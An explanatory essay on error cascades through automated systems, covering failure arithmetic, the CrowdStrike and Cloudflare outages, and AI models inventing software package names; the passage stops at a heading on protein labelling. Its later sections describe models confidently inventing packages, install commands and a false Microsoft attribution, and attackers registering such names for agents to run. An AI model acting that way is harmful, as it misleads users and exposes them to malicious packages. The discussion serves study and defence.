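# How a single AI error cascades through chains of automated systems

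## What a chain of automated consumers is and how an error moves along it

Much of the data that software reads comes from other software. A computer installs an update sent by a server, or an AI model summarises a document that another model drafted, and usually nobody looks at what passes between the two. When one system makes a mistake, the next may act on it, and so may the systems that read the next one's output. A cascade is a sequence in which one error causes further errors or failures in systems that depend on the one where it began.

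In a hypothetical chain, a medical supplies wholesaler uses an AI model to read scanned delivery notes. The wholesaler has no gloves left when 40 boxes arrive, and the model reads the 40 on the note as 400. A second program records 400 boxes in the stock table. A third program, which orders more whenever the recorded stock falls below 100, checks the table every night and orders nothing. Two weeks later, all 40 boxes are gone, but the table still shows 360.

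The misreading is the seed error, the first wrong output, which leads to the later errors. The model is upstream of the stock program because the stock program takes the model's output as input, and the stock program is downstream of the model. The stock program and the ordering program are both automated consumers, meaning programs, models or agents that act on another system's output without a person reading it first. An agent is an AI model that carries out a task over several steps, using tools or messaging other agents. A handoff is the point at which one system's output becomes another's input. The wholesaler's chain has two handoffs, and neither has a checkpoint, a check at a handoff that can block, correct or delay an output. The table also lacks provenance, a record of where a piece of data came from, so someone who looks up the gloves sees "400" and cannot tell whether a person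 counted them or a model read the number off a scan.

*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) uses the word "seed" in the same way and gives a larger example, also invented. A forecasting agent reads "10.5K units" on a bar chart as "105K". Other agents then order materials, book factory overtime and reserve trucks for ten times the real demand. Reid and colleagues argue that an agent typically accepts such a number as a valid premise, whereas a human colleague might have questioned it. That is plausible, but an invented example cannot show how often this happens, and people pass on wrong numbers too.

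### What can happen at a handoff

Engineers who study the reliability of computer systems had a vocabulary for this before language models existed. In 2004 Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, described how trouble gets from one component to another. An error can sit inside component A without affecting anything else. If it reaches the interface where A delivers its service, A has failed, and A's failure acts on component B as a fault from outside, which puts an error inside B. Many errors never get that far. The Software Engineering Institute (2016), a research centre at Carnegie Mellon University, built a notation for system designs on similar ideas. In it a component can be the source of an error, pass on an error that it receives, or absorb it. Between them the two accounts cover most of what can happen to the wholesaler's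 400:

- A checkpoint catches the error. A program compares the 400 with the original order for 40 boxes and holds the entry back.
- The error disappears and nobody notices. A hand count happens to overwrite the entry before the ordering program runs, or no program ever reads that row.
- The consumer copies the error, as the stock program does when it stores 400.
- The consumer changes the error into another form. The ordering program turns a wrong number into a missing order.
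- Fan-out multiplies the error. Fan-out is the number of consumers that read one output. If an accounting program, an insurance program and a sales website also read the stock table, one wrong row misleads four systems.

How a component handles errors can change with its condition. The Software Engineering Institute gives the example of one that absorbs bad data when fully working but passes it on when partly broken. If a designer has not specified what a component does with errors, the institute's method assumes the worst case, in which every incoming error goes out through every output. That seems a sensible default for any handoff that nobody has examined.

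How soon anyone notices depends largely on whether the failure is loud or silent. A loud failure shows itself, as a crash does. A silent failure leaves a plausible wrong result, such as 400 boxes of gloves. (The older literature can confuse here. Avižienis and colleagues distinguish "signaled" from "unsignaled" failures, and they keep "silent failure" for a system that delivers nothing at all, which its users may notice at once.)

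Whether an error goes unnoticed depends partly on what the consumer can compare the value with. The Software Engineering Institute distinguishes value errors that can be detected from the value alone, such as a number outside the permitted range, from those that nobody could recognise with the information available. A wholesaler can easily own 400 boxes of gloves, so a range check would accept that number, but it is obviously wrong when compared with the order for 40 boxes.

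Consumers can also make a loud failure silent. In one of the institute's examples, a component receives an impossible sensor reading and substitutes an estimate based on earlier readings. This keeps the system running, which may be what the designer wants. But if the estimate is wrong, the component has replaced an obvious error with one that looks normal.

### The arithmetic of a long chain

If each of n steps is correct with probability p and nothing repairs a wrong step, the whole chain is correct with probability p^n. With p = 0.99 and n = 100, that probability is about 0.37, so nearly two chains in three contain an error even though each step fails only once in a hundred times.

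| Each step right | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% | practically 0 |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) rearranges the formula to give the length at which the chance of success falls to s, which is ln(s)/ln(p). For s = 50%, this is 69 steps at 99% per-step accuracy and 693 steps at 99.9%, so a gain of less than one percentage point makes the chain about ten times as long. The philosopher Toby Ord (2025) points out in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* that under a constant failure rate, doubling a task's length squares the chance of success, so 50% becomes 25%.

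The formula assumes that steps fail independently, each with the same probability, and that nothing corrects an error once it has happened. Real chains violate both assumptions, which can make them less or more reliable than the formula predicts.

One error can make the next more likely. Sinha and colleagues gave language models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge, and all but the smallest models got the first step right almost every time. Accuracy on individual turns still fell as the task went on. To find out why, the researchers altered the record of earlier turns to include a chosen share of wrong answers. The more wrong answers the record held, the worse the models did at turn 100. The effect did not appear in Qwen3 models that generated a stretch of reasoning before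 each answer, so it depends on the model and is not common to all chains.

A step can also be less reliable simply because it belongs to a longer task. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) had a small open model, Qwen3-8B, work through chains of simple arithmetic. The model got all 24 steps of a 24-step task right in 697 of 800 runs, but when the same steps began a 48-step task, it got them all right in only 573 of 800. Most of the drop came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. Zhao also found a drop in a second open model. For models like these, raising a p measured on a short chain to a higher power will overestimate a long chain's chance of success.

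A good fit to the overall curve doesn't prove the assumptions either. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) tested nine models on four kinds of task, and the p^n shape fitted better than two alternatives in 28 of the 36 model-task combinations. But within the longer runs, accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third to 0.44 in the last. Most of the models were older or small, so the scores don't show how well current systems would perform.

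Chains can also succeed more often than the independence assumption predicts. If half of all jobs never go wrong and the other half go wrong at 2% of steps, the average step is still right 99% of the time, but 57% of 100-step chains succeed instead of 37%, because the errors are concentrated in the same chains. This makes it harder to infer a failure rate from success rates on tasks of different lengths. Ord found in 2025 that a constant rate roughly fitted such data from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. By 2026, Zhao reports, Ord had instead concluded that failure rates "systematically decline as the task goes on". Zhao shows that success rates cannot establish such a decline either, because a mixture of tasks with constant but different failure rates can produce the same pattern.

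Correction makes a far bigger difference. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used a language model to solve the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between three pegs, with 20 disks. The solution takes 2^20 − 1 moves, or 1,048,575. They gave each move to a separate call of the model and kept drawing answers until one answer led every other by three votes. The system made no wrong move. If a single answer is right with probability p, and only one wrong answer competes with it, the chance that a wrong answer wins by a lead of k votes is

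(1 − p)^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k).

With p = 0.999 and k = 3, that is about one in a billion. Without voting, the chance of a million correct moves in a row at the same p is effectively zero.

Voting works this well only if the votes fail independently. It is weakened by correlated errors, which different systems make on the same inputs more often than chance would produce. Repeated calls to one model can also share errors. When Meyerson and colleagues included overlong and badly formatted answers in their count, the first two votes were both wrong on far more moves than the one or two that independence predicts. Discarding such answers removed part of the excess. The puzzle was also a favourable case, because each step had one correct move and the prompt already contained the winning strategy, and few handoffs in a business have either advantage.

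So p^n is a useful reference point, but a poor forecast for any particular chain until someone has measured that chain at its full length.

### Length and fan-out are separate dangers

The formula gives the chance that a chain contains an error. It leaves out how many people or systems the error reaches.

If a ten-step chain in which each step is right 99% of the time runs separately for each of 10,000 customers, about 9.6% of the runs go wrong. About 960 customers then get wrong results, which mostly differ from one another. If 10,000 consumers instead read a single output that is also right 99% of the time, the chain has only one step and is much safer by the p^n measure, but there is a 1% chance that all 10,000 get the same wrong result.

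On average the shared output produces 100 wrong results, compared with the long chain's 960. But the average hides the fact that the shared output can produce 10,000 at once, and an organisation that can cope with a steady trickle of mistakes may be unable to cope with that. Making the shared output more reliable makes these large failures rarer but no smaller. A staged release can limit their size, because the operator sends a change to a small share of consumers first and extends it only if they stay healthy. If the first 100 consumers crash, the other 9,900 never receive the change. But if the first 100 store a wrong number without crashing, they may look healthy, and the change may then go out to the rest.

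Comparing the copies does not help either. If an error arises before copying, every copy carries it, and ten thousand consumers could compare their values and find that they all agree. The Software Engineering Institute has a separate category for such errors because they appear in every copy.

Many real systems are long chains with fan-out, meaning that several systems read each output. If ten systems read every output, an error in the first output can reach 10,000 systems at the fourth handoff, while the same error made just before that handoff reaches ten.

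### Consumers that nobody declared

Counting the systems that read an output is often hard. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015), an early account of this problem in machine learning by engineers at Google, described "undeclared consumers": systems that use a model's output without the knowledge of the people who maintain the model. This happens easily when a model writes its predictions to a file or log that other teams can open, and engineers under deadline pressure use whatever signal is easiest to get. The maintainers then change the model without knowing what else will change. The paper notes that the same problem is called "visibility debt" in older software engineering. Tools could already trace which pieces of code depended on which, but comparable tools for data were much rarer.

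The paper's other lasting term, "correction cascade", refers to a stack of models, not a sequence of errors. Suppose a team has a model for one problem and needs to solve a slightly different one. Instead of building a new model, it trains a small one to correct the old model's output. Another team later adds a correction on top of that. The stack can reach what the paper calls an improvement deadlock, in which making any single model more accurate makes the whole system worse.

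Even a repair can start a cascade. Suppose a warehouse scale reads two kilograms too heavy, and a downstream model has learned to correct for this. When a technician fixes the scale, the model's estimates become two kilograms too light. Sculley and colleagues warn about silent fixes like this to badly calibrated signals. They suggest that consumers use a frozen version of a signal until someone has vetted the new one, although the frozen version may go out of date. They wrote from experience at Google and did not measure how often this happens.

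They also noted that a chain can loop back on itself, because a model may influence the data its developers later train it on. The loop is most direct with synthetic data, which is training data that a model produced. The next model trained on this data can learn the errors in it.

Real incidents and controlled experiments let us follow an error through each handoff and see whether the consumer copied or changed it, how many others read the result, and whether any checkpoint had the information to stop it. They can also show whether the harm came mainly from the number of steps or the number of readers, which can't be determined from p^n.

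## Two automatic updates that crashed the systems reading them: CrowdStrike in 2024 and Cloudflare in 2025

In July 2024, an update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. In November 2025, a faulty file took down much of the network of Cloudflare, a company that filters and forwards traffic for many websites. The seed errors were ordinary programming mistakes made by people, not by an AI model. Software then delivered each bad file to the machines that used it, and nobody looked at it on the way. Both companies later published detailed accounts, so we can follow the errors through each handoff. Both chains were short, and most of the damage came from fan-out.

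### CrowdStrike: 21 fields and 20 values

CrowdStrike's Falcon product watches for signs of an attack using a sensor, a program installed on each customer's machine. On Windows, part of the sensor runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system. From there it can see programs start and files change, but a fault in the kernel can crash the whole computer.

The sensor received two kinds of update. New versions of the software went first to CrowdStrike's own staff, then to early adopters and then to everyone else, according to the company's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). Customers could also choose to stay one or two versions behind. Detection rules went out several times a day in data files called channel files, according to CrowdStrike's *Technical Details* (2024). These files were not released in stages, and customers had much less control over when they arrived. Channel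 files contain configuration data and no code, as CrowdStrike stressed, but bad data can still crash the program that reads it.

A detection rule works like a filled-in form. Programmers build the blank form into the sensor, and CrowdStrike's detection engineers later fill in copies of it. Each field holds either a pattern to look for or a wildcard, which matches anything. When something relevant happens on the computer, the sensor lists values that describe the event and compares each value with the field in the same position.

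In February 2024 CrowdStrike added a template to its sensor software for detecting attacks that misuse named pipes, which Windows programs use to pass data to each other. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the template's definition listed 21 fields, but the code that gathered the values supplied only 20. CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary* (2024) describes the same mismatch in reverse, with the sensor expecting 20 fields and the update providing 21. The mismatch was harmless as long as field 21 held a wildcard, because the sensor then didn't need the missing value.

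Until July, field 21 always held a wildcard. The automated tests used a fixed set of 12 cases, all with hand-prepared rules that had a wildcard there. For a stress test on 5 March, CrowdStrike used a rule designed to match any possible value. Between 5 March and 24 April, the company sent customers four real rules, also with a wildcard in field 21, and all four worked. Each success made the form look safer, though none had tested the broken field.

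On 19 July CrowdStrike published two more rules, and one of them had a real pattern in field 21. The file went out at 04:09 UTC. The next time Windows notified the sensor of an event of the kind the rule covered, the sensor tried to read a 21st value from a list of 20. It read the memory just past the end of the list and treated the contents as the address of a piece of text. The address was invalid, and Windows crashed.

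### A validator that shared the mistake

A program called the Content Validator checked channel files before publication, and it passed this one. CrowdStrike lists this as a logic error in the validator, but the problem was mostly the definition it checked files against, which gave the form 21 fields. The validator therefore accepted a pattern in field 21. The tool in which engineers wrote the rules took its fields from the same definition. The validator could have caught an entry in a 22nd field, but it could not detect that the definition itself did not match the sensor.

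The equivalent in the wholesaler's chain would be to check the 400 boxes of gloves against a second copy of the model's own reading. The two would match even if the reading was wrong, so a useful check needs information from a different source from the error.

According to the preliminary review, CrowdStrike published the file because of the testing in March, its trust in the validator, and the success of the earlier rules. None of these showed whether a sensor could handle a pattern in field 21, the broken field. The tests and the earlier rules had all avoided that field, and the validator relied on a definition that was wrong for the sensor in use.

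Either of two simple checks would have helped. CrowdStrike could have counted the values that the sensor code actually supplied and compared that number with the definition. It wrote such a check on the day of the crash and had it working in its build tools by 27 July. It could also have loaded the new file on a Windows computer before sending it to customers. The Stack, a technology news site, criticised CrowdStrike for relying on the validator instead of testing how updates behaved on real machines. The criticism seems fair, because CrowdStrike already had a test environment with various operating systems. It had used that environment to test the new form with a single sample rule, but did not repeat the test for each later rule. A test machine would almost certainly have crashed at the first relevant event.

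### What 78 minutes of delivery did

CrowdStrike withdrew the faulty content at 05:27 UTC, 78 minutes after releasing it. Computers that came online later never received it, and Mac and Linux machines don't use this channel file. But as Tokar (2026) points out in *The 21st Field*, the 78 minutes cover only the time during which the file went out, and the outage lasted much longer. A crashed computer still had the bad file on its disk, and the sensor loads early when Windows starts. GeekWire described the repair as starting the machine in safe mode, which loads only the essentials, and deleting the file. Someone often had to do this machine by machine. By 29 July, ten days after the release, about 99% of CrowdStrike's Windows sensors were back online.

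Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the crash affected 8.5 million machines, less than one percent of all Windows computers. A count of machines can badly understate the harm when they belong to organisations such as airlines and hospitals. Large organisations with critical services were heavy users of Falcon, and the crash grounded flights, forced broadcasters off the air and left people without access to health care or banking, as Insurance Journal (2024) reported.

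CrowdStrike's repairs covered nearly every point where the error could have been stopped. The company made the sensor supply all 21 values and added a check to stop it reading past the end of the list. It also wrote tests that put a real pattern in every field of every form, and began to test each new rule. It introduced staged release for channel files and gave customers more control over when to accept them. The length check is the simplest of these repairs and would have prevented this crash by itself. Staged release works without anyone having to guess in advance which field will be wrong.

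### Cloudflare: how a permission change reached a bot detector

A request for a page on a site that uses Cloudflare passes through a program that Cloudflare calls its core proxy. The proxy runs a machine-learning model that scores each request by how likely it is to have come from a person rather than a bot (an automated program). Website owners can write rules that block requests with low scores.

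The model needs a list of the traits, or features, that it should look at. In November 2025 a database query produced a new version of this list every five minutes, and Cloudflare's systems sent the file to every machine in the network. So there was an AI model in this chain, but it was downstream of the error. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince (2025), in *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*, gave a full account within hours of the recovery. The error moved like this:

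1. At 11:05 UTC on 18 November, engineers changed the permissions on a group of database servers. Previously, a user who asked for a description of the tables would see only those in a database called "default". After the change the user would also see the underlying tables, in a database called "r0", where the servers actually stored the data.
2. The query that built the feature file asked for the columns of a particular table but did not specify which database it wanted. It now got the columns from "default" and then more rows for the same columns from "r0".
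3. The program that built the file turned each row into a feature, so the file filled up with duplicates.
4. The distribution system sent the enlarged file to the whole network.
5. The bot detector had a limit of 200 features, because it reserved memory for them in advance. It normally used about 60, so the limit had seemed generous. The new file went over it.
6. The code that checked the limit returned an error. The code that had asked for the check made no provision for an error and simply stopped. Visitors to the affected websites got an error page.

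(Prince writes that the file doubled in size, but twice 60 is only 120. To pass 200, the number of features must have more than tripled. The post-mortem says at one point that the rows "more than" doubled and does not explain the rest.)

The permission change was itself an improvement, because it gave users a more accurate view of the tables they could already reach. But the query's author had assumed that the query would return results from only one database, and the change made that assumption false. This resembles the silent fixes that Sculley and colleagues warned about.

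CrowdStrike's checkpoint passed the bad file, whereas Cloudflare's last checkpoint, the limit of 200, detected that something was wrong with its file. Cloudflare's program could then have used an older file that worked or let traffic through without a score. Cloudflare had not programmed it to do either, so it crashed despite detecting the problem.

### Why it looked like an attack

For a while Cloudflare's network kept recovering and failing again. The engineers were introducing the permission change to the database cluster one part at a time, and the query, which ran every five minutes, could run on any part. When it ran on a part that already had the new permissions, it produced a bad file and the network went down. The network recovered when the query next ran on a part with the old permissions and produced a good file. Eventually every part had the new permissions, so every file was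 bad and the network stayed down.

Internal faults do not usually come and go like this, so staff suspected a very large denial-of-service attack, in which an attacker floods a network with traffic. Cloudflare had recently dealt with several. Then the company's public status page, which it hosts outside its own network so that the page will survive an outage, also went down. This was a coincidence, but some of the team took it as a sign that somebody was attacking both the network and the page.

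Cloudflare was introducing the permission change in stages, which is normally the careful way to do it, but the resulting feature file went everywhere at once. The staged rollout therefore did nothing to limit the damage from the file, and it even made the cause harder to find. It would have helped only if a person or program had compared the files from the two halves of the cluster, since a sudden jump in the number of features would have been easy to spot.

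Prince gives these times for the outage:

| Time (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11:05 | Engineers change the database permissions |
| 11:20 or 11:28 | Failures begin (the text gives the earlier time, the timeline the later one) |
| 11:31 | An automated test detects a problem |
| 11:32 | Staff begin to investigate |
| 13:05 | A workaround for two internal services reduces the impact |
| 13:37 | Staff are confident that the feature file is the trigger and work on restoring an old version |
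| 14:24 | Staff stop new files from going out, and a test with the old file succeeds |
| 14:30 | The old file is in place everywhere and most traffic flows again |
| 17:06 | The last affected services recover |

ThousandEyes (2025), a company that monitors internet services from outside, also saw the failures start at about 11:30. Cloudflare's staff detected the problem within minutes but took about two hours to find the cause. They spent most of that time on the first symptom they had noticed, trouble in Workers KV, a storage service that depended on the core proxy. They tried to fix it by redirecting traffic and limiting accounts. Once they knew that the file was the cause, they replaced it in less than an hour.

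The error had meanwhile spread beyond bot detection. Workers KV failed because the proxy failed, and so did Cloudflare's login service, Access, and Turnstile, the test it uses to tell people from bots on login pages. Cloudflare used Turnstile on its own customer dashboard, so most customers could not log in to change their settings. Its debugging tools automatically attached extra information to each error, and there were so many errors that this work slowed down the rest of the network. After the good file was restored, a backlog of login attempts overloaded the dashboard between about 14:40 and 15:30. The outage disrupted services including X, ChatGPT, Canva and Discord, according to Moneylife's *Cloudflare CEO Says Global Internet Meltdown Triggered by Faulty Database Update*.

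### The same file, loud in one proxy and silent in another

At the time, Cloudflare was moving its customers from an old version of the proxy to a new one, and both versions received the bad file. The new version crashed. The old version kept running, but it could no longer calculate bot scores properly and gave every request a score of zero.

Website owners who did not use the scores noticed nothing. During the outage, Cloudflare's engineers moved Workers KV and Access back to an earlier version of the proxy because the effects there were smaller. But if a website had a rule to block bots, the low score of zero made the rule treat every visitor as a bot and block real people. A shop with such a rule could have turned away customers all morning while its own servers appeared to be working normally.

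The old proxy had replaced a missing score with a plausible one, so the downstream rule could not distinguish between requests that were certainly from bots and requests whose score was missing. The component in the Software Engineering Institute's example similarly replaces an impossible sensor reading with an estimate, but the proxy's replacement was the worst possible value for a website that blocks bots.

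A second outage less than three weeks later makes it harder to conclude that the old program was more robust, or that crashing at least reveals errors more openly. On 5 December, Cloudflare was trying to protect customers from a newly disclosed flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites (Cloudflare, 2025). Engineers began gradually releasing a change that let the proxy hold more of each request in memory for inspection. An internal testing tool could not handle the larger size. Since the tool had no effect on customers, they turned it off, using a system that sent changes to the whole network within seconds.

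To turn the tool off, they used a kill switch that staff had used successfully to disable misbehaving rules in earlier incidents, but never on this type of rule. In the old proxy, the code skipped the rule as intended, then tried to look up the result the rule would have produced. Because there was no result, the proxy returned errors. For 25 minutes, this affected about 28% of the web traffic that Cloudflare served. The mistake had been in the code for years, but as with CrowdStrike's field 21, the earlier successful uses had not exercised the faulty part.

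This time the old proxy failed and the new one did not, the reverse of what happened in November. Cloudflare correctly points out that the new proxy's programming language, Rust, prevents this kind of mistake, but the code that crashed in November was also written in Rust.

### Fail stale, fail open or fail closed

In all three incidents, the company had a careful process for releasing software, but the bad change went through a faster one. Cloudflare acknowledged this in *Code Orange* (2025), a repair plan published two weeks after the December outage. It released new software first to employees' traffic and then to growing shares of customers, and its systems could reverse a release automatically. Configuration changes, including updates to the feature file, reached the whole network in seconds.

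In May 2026 Cloudflare reported that it had finished the work the previous month. A new internal system, called Snapstone, bundles a configuration change into a package, releases it in stages and watches the health of the machines that have received it. If something goes wrong, it restores the previous version automatically. Cloudflare has also begun to run separate copies of some services for different groups of customers. Changes to its Workers service, which runs customers' code, go first to people on the free plan. (This limits the total harm, though customers on the free plan may not see the appeal.)

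The company also went through its main services and decided what each should do when it receives something that it cannot use. There are three options:

- To fail stale is to keep using the last version that worked.
- To fail open is to let traffic through without the check.
- To fail closed is to block whatever the system cannot check.

Cloudflare's new rule is to fail stale where possible. If there is no usable old version, the choice between failing open and failing closed depends on whether reduced service is better than none. Bot detection should fail open, because an hour of unwanted bots usually does a website less harm than an hour offline. For a login system, it is safer to fail closed, as Access did in November. Many people could not log in, but no one whose login failed reached the application behind it.

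A less obvious drawback of failing closed is that people look for ways around the failure. After the November outage, Krebs on Security (2025) published questions for organisations to ask about their own reactions, such as who had approved emergency routing changes, and whether staff had moved work to personal devices or opened accounts with new vendors "just for now". Someone who routes traffic around Cloudflare to restore a website also removes Cloudflare's protection from it. In practice, this is failing open, but with less planning and possibly for longer.

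Cloudflare says that if the November file appeared again, the proxy would reject it and keep using the old one, or let traffic through if it had no old one. Snapstone would detect the failure early, before it affected more than a small percentage of traffic. This is the company's own prediction, but the mechanism is simple and I see no reason to doubt it for this file. A new coding rule also bans the shortcut that turned the error into a crash. An AI model checks code against such rules and sends possible violations to a person to review.

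### The case for sending updates quickly

Both companies sent out these updates quickly because attackers change their methods, and a defence that arrives late may be useless. Prince called it critical that Cloudflare's feature file go out frequently and rapidly, and CrowdStrike designed its channel files so that it could respond to new attack techniques without waiting for a software release.

The argument has become stronger since. Cerrudo (2026), in *Hackers Exploit Flaws Within 35 Minutes, CrowdStrike Finds*, reports that among the exploited flaws CrowdStrike observed that had public attack code, attackers struck 91% within 48 hours, and the fastest took 35 minutes. The figure excludes flaws that nobody exploited, so it doesn't mean that nine in ten flaws lead to an attack within two days. CrowdStrike also has an interest in selling fast protection. Still, a defender cannot know beforehand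 which flaws will be attacked that quickly.

Goldstein (2026), who ran technology for the city of Chicago and later for a hedge fund, writes in *The massive (AI?) cyber outages revealed every board's blind spot on ROI* about letting updates "bake in", which meant waiting for other organisations to discover any problems first, but says "we no longer have that luxury". However, Goldstein was responding to a run of outages in November 2026 at Microsoft, the US Federal Aviation Administration and several large companies, which the organisations themselves attributed to routine work and software faults, including a router installation and a disaster-recovery test, rather than attacks. By contrast, former security officials quoted on the same outages in *Recent tech outages raise concerns over how agencies, businesses maintain critical systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026) warned that hurrying to fix flaws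 can itself cause downtime.

I think the two sides partly mean different delays. Baking in can take days or weeks, but a staged release can be much shorter if failures appear quickly. On 18 November, Cloudflare's automated test detected the problem three to eleven minutes after it began, depending on which start time is right. CrowdStrike's file crashed a computer at the next relevant event. In both cases, a first stage of perhaps 15 minutes on a small share of machines would probably have been enough to reveal the failure, and defenders have at least that long in most attacks.

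Staged updates can also be frequent. In one week in April 2026, Cloudflare started more than 50 releases of the Workers software, roughly one every three and a half hours, and later releases often began before earlier ones had reached the whole network. A file that changes every five minutes is harder to stage, and Cloudflare has not published how long its stages take for the bot detector. But delays do little harm if the detector fails stale, because it keeps working with a slightly older file while a new one waits or fails. Cloudflare's own assessment was that customers would have lost at most the bot detector's latest fine-tuning in November. The company also concluded that being able to change the whole network almost instantly, though useful, "is rarely necessary".

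The new design works only if the failure is detected. Each team at Cloudflare chooses the measurements used to judge whether a release is healthy. If the bot detection team had measured only error pages, the old proxy would have passed in November, because it gave every visitor a score of zero and produced no errors. The limit of 200 features also would not have stopped a file that had only doubled, to 120. The detector would have loaded it, and if the duplicates had distorted the scores, the proxy would not have switched to the last good file, because it would have detected no error.

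## Wrong entries copied from shared records: an invented software package and mislabelled proteins

Cloudflare ended its November outage by replacing one file, which worked because the company controlled every copy. When people and programs copy an entry from a public record, nobody controls the copies, and often nobody knows where they are. In October 2025 a language model invented the name of a software tool, and by January 2026 instructions to run it had reached 237 code collections. The problem is much larger in biology, where software has been copying wrong protein descriptions from one database entry to the next since at least the 1990s.

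### A tool that did not exist

Programmers who write in JavaScript, the main language of web pages, get many of their tools from npm, a public registry of software packages. The command "npx" followed by a package's name runs that package, downloading it first if necessary. The npm package jscodeshift, from Facebook, rewrites old code automatically, and react-codemod, from the React team, does the same for React programs. No package called react-codeshift existed until January 2026.

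In *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, Eriksen traced the name to a single update on 17 October 2025, which added 47 files to a public project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The files were "skills", instructions for an AI agent on how to do a certain kind of job, and a language model had written them. At least two, one on modernising React programs and one on upgrading a program's packages, included an instruction to run react-codeshift. The model had apparently merged the two real names. It had also made up file paths for the rewriting rules, in the style of the real ones. Eriksen found no sign that a person had reviewed the update.

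Most of the copying happened through forks. A fork is a complete copy of a GitHub project under another user's name, made in a few clicks. About 100 forks kept the React file in its original place. One user copied it into more than 30 projects, and a few people moved it to different folders. One copy was translated into Japanese, and another was edited to use "bunx", a rival command that does the same job, instead of "npx", but both kept the invented name.

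The spread was narrower than the figure of 237 suggests, because someone who forks a project copies every file in it and may never open most of them. Eriksen called the spread "viral, but shallow" and found no major or popular project among the 237.

### What a few downloads a day can prove

Eriksen registered the name with an empty package on 14 January 2026 and tracked its downloads. The package had about 74 downloads on the first day and 4, 1, 3, 1 and 3 on the next five. According to Eriksen, a package that nobody wants typically gets 60 to 100 downloads on its first day, from security scanners and services that copy the whole registry, and none after that. Eriksen concluded that the later downloads came from agents following the skill files.

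That may well be right, since the files were written for agents. But the evidence is 12 downloads in five days, and download counts don't record who asked for a package. A person trying out the command or a late scanner would also raise the count. Eriksen works for Aikido, a company that sells protection against bad packages. A second Aikido article, Durnas's *What is Slopsquatting?*, repeats the conclusion without adding evidence. Nobody was harmed, because the package was empty.

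Durnas also describes an earlier experiment with much larger numbers. In 2024 Bar Lanyado of Lasso Security noticed that AI models kept recommending a Python package called huggingface-cli. The real tool had a different package name. Lanyado published an empty package under the invented name, and it had more than 30,000 downloads in three months. Alibaba had copied the wrong install command into the public instructions for one of its projects. Those downloads don't show whether agents were involved either, but they show that invented names reach people who act on them.

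The react-codeshift chain had a checkpoint near its end. Before npx downloads a new package, it displays the name and asks whether to proceed. An agent or human answering the prompt sees only a name that looks right, and Eriksen expects both to say yes. Searching the registry or running the command once in October would have been a far better check, because the registry had no package by that name.

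Both of those checks stopped working in January, when the package was created. Anyone can register an unclaimed name, including an attacker. A program that only checks whether a package exists would now approve react-codeshift, so Eriksen advises also checking who published a package.

### How often models invent package names

The best-known measurement of how often models invent package names comes from Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*. They gave programming questions to 16 models and collected 576,000 Python and JavaScript code samples. They took package names from the install commands and also asked each model which packages its code needed. Of the 2.23 million names, 19.7% referred to packages that did not exist. The rate was 5.2% for the three commercial models and 21.7% for the 13 open ones, which anyone can download and run. The overall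 figure therefore mostly describes open models from 2023 and early 2024, many of them small.

The models often repeated their invented names. Spracklen and colleagues took 500 questions that had produced an invented name and asked each one ten more times. The same name came back every time for 43% of the questions and never came back for 39%. The voting method that Meyerson and colleagues used on the Towers of Hanoi would remove most of the names that never came back, but not those that a model gives every time. Asking a model separately whether a name is valid might work better. When Spracklen's team showed four models a mixture of real and invented names and asked which were valid, three of them were right more than 75% of the time.

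Newer models invent package names less often than the old average. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, put the same questions to five models in April 2026, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models invented between 3.6% and 5.0% of the package names, about the same rate as commercial models in 2024. The one open model was no worse than the others. All five now have successors, and Churilov did not test agents that can look names up, so the rate for a current agent could be lower.

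In Churilov's test, 2.2% to 3.4% of all answers contained at least one invented name. If the 47 skill files had been independent answers of that kind, the chance that at least one contained an invented name would have been between about 64% and 80%. Skill files differ from answers to programming questions, so this is only a rough guide, but it suggests that an invented name in the October update was not especially bad luck.

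Smaller models do much worse. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports an average hallucination rate of 24.7% for Python across eight models. In each of three model families, the rate was 18 to 20 percentage points lower for the larger models than for the smaller ones. The average would have been 32.3% if the researchers had counted Python's built-in modules, which don't need to be installed, as inventions.

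Churilov ran into a similar problem. Earlier versions of the paper gave rates of up to 6.1% and listed 127 names as invented by all five models. In November 2026 Churilov checked the names against the live registries and cut the list to 104. Many of the discarded names came from correct code that refers to a package by a different name from the one used to install it. Anyone who quoted the older figures is now passing on numbers that Churilov has withdrawn.

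Within about six months, people had registered 25 of the 2,282 invented names in the corrected data, at least one of them with malicious software. Some of the other registrations may belong to researchers who, like Eriksen, wanted to keep attackers from using a name.

A model may also accept an invented name from another source. In one example in *Refusing the Impossible* (2026), a user with a deadline asked for help with a package that does not exist, and 16 of 17 models responded as if it did. One of them supplied an install command, a list of settings and a security tip. Asked about a different invented package, the model with the lowest overall error rate in the study attributed it to Microsoft. This is worse than only repeating the name, because a reader who trusts Microsoft has less reason to look the package up.

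*PackMonitor* (2026) checks package names while the model is still writing them. That seems the right point to check, since it comes before any copying. But the method needs a list of acceptable packages, and if the list includes everything in the registry, it will include whatever strangers have put there.

### How software labels a protein

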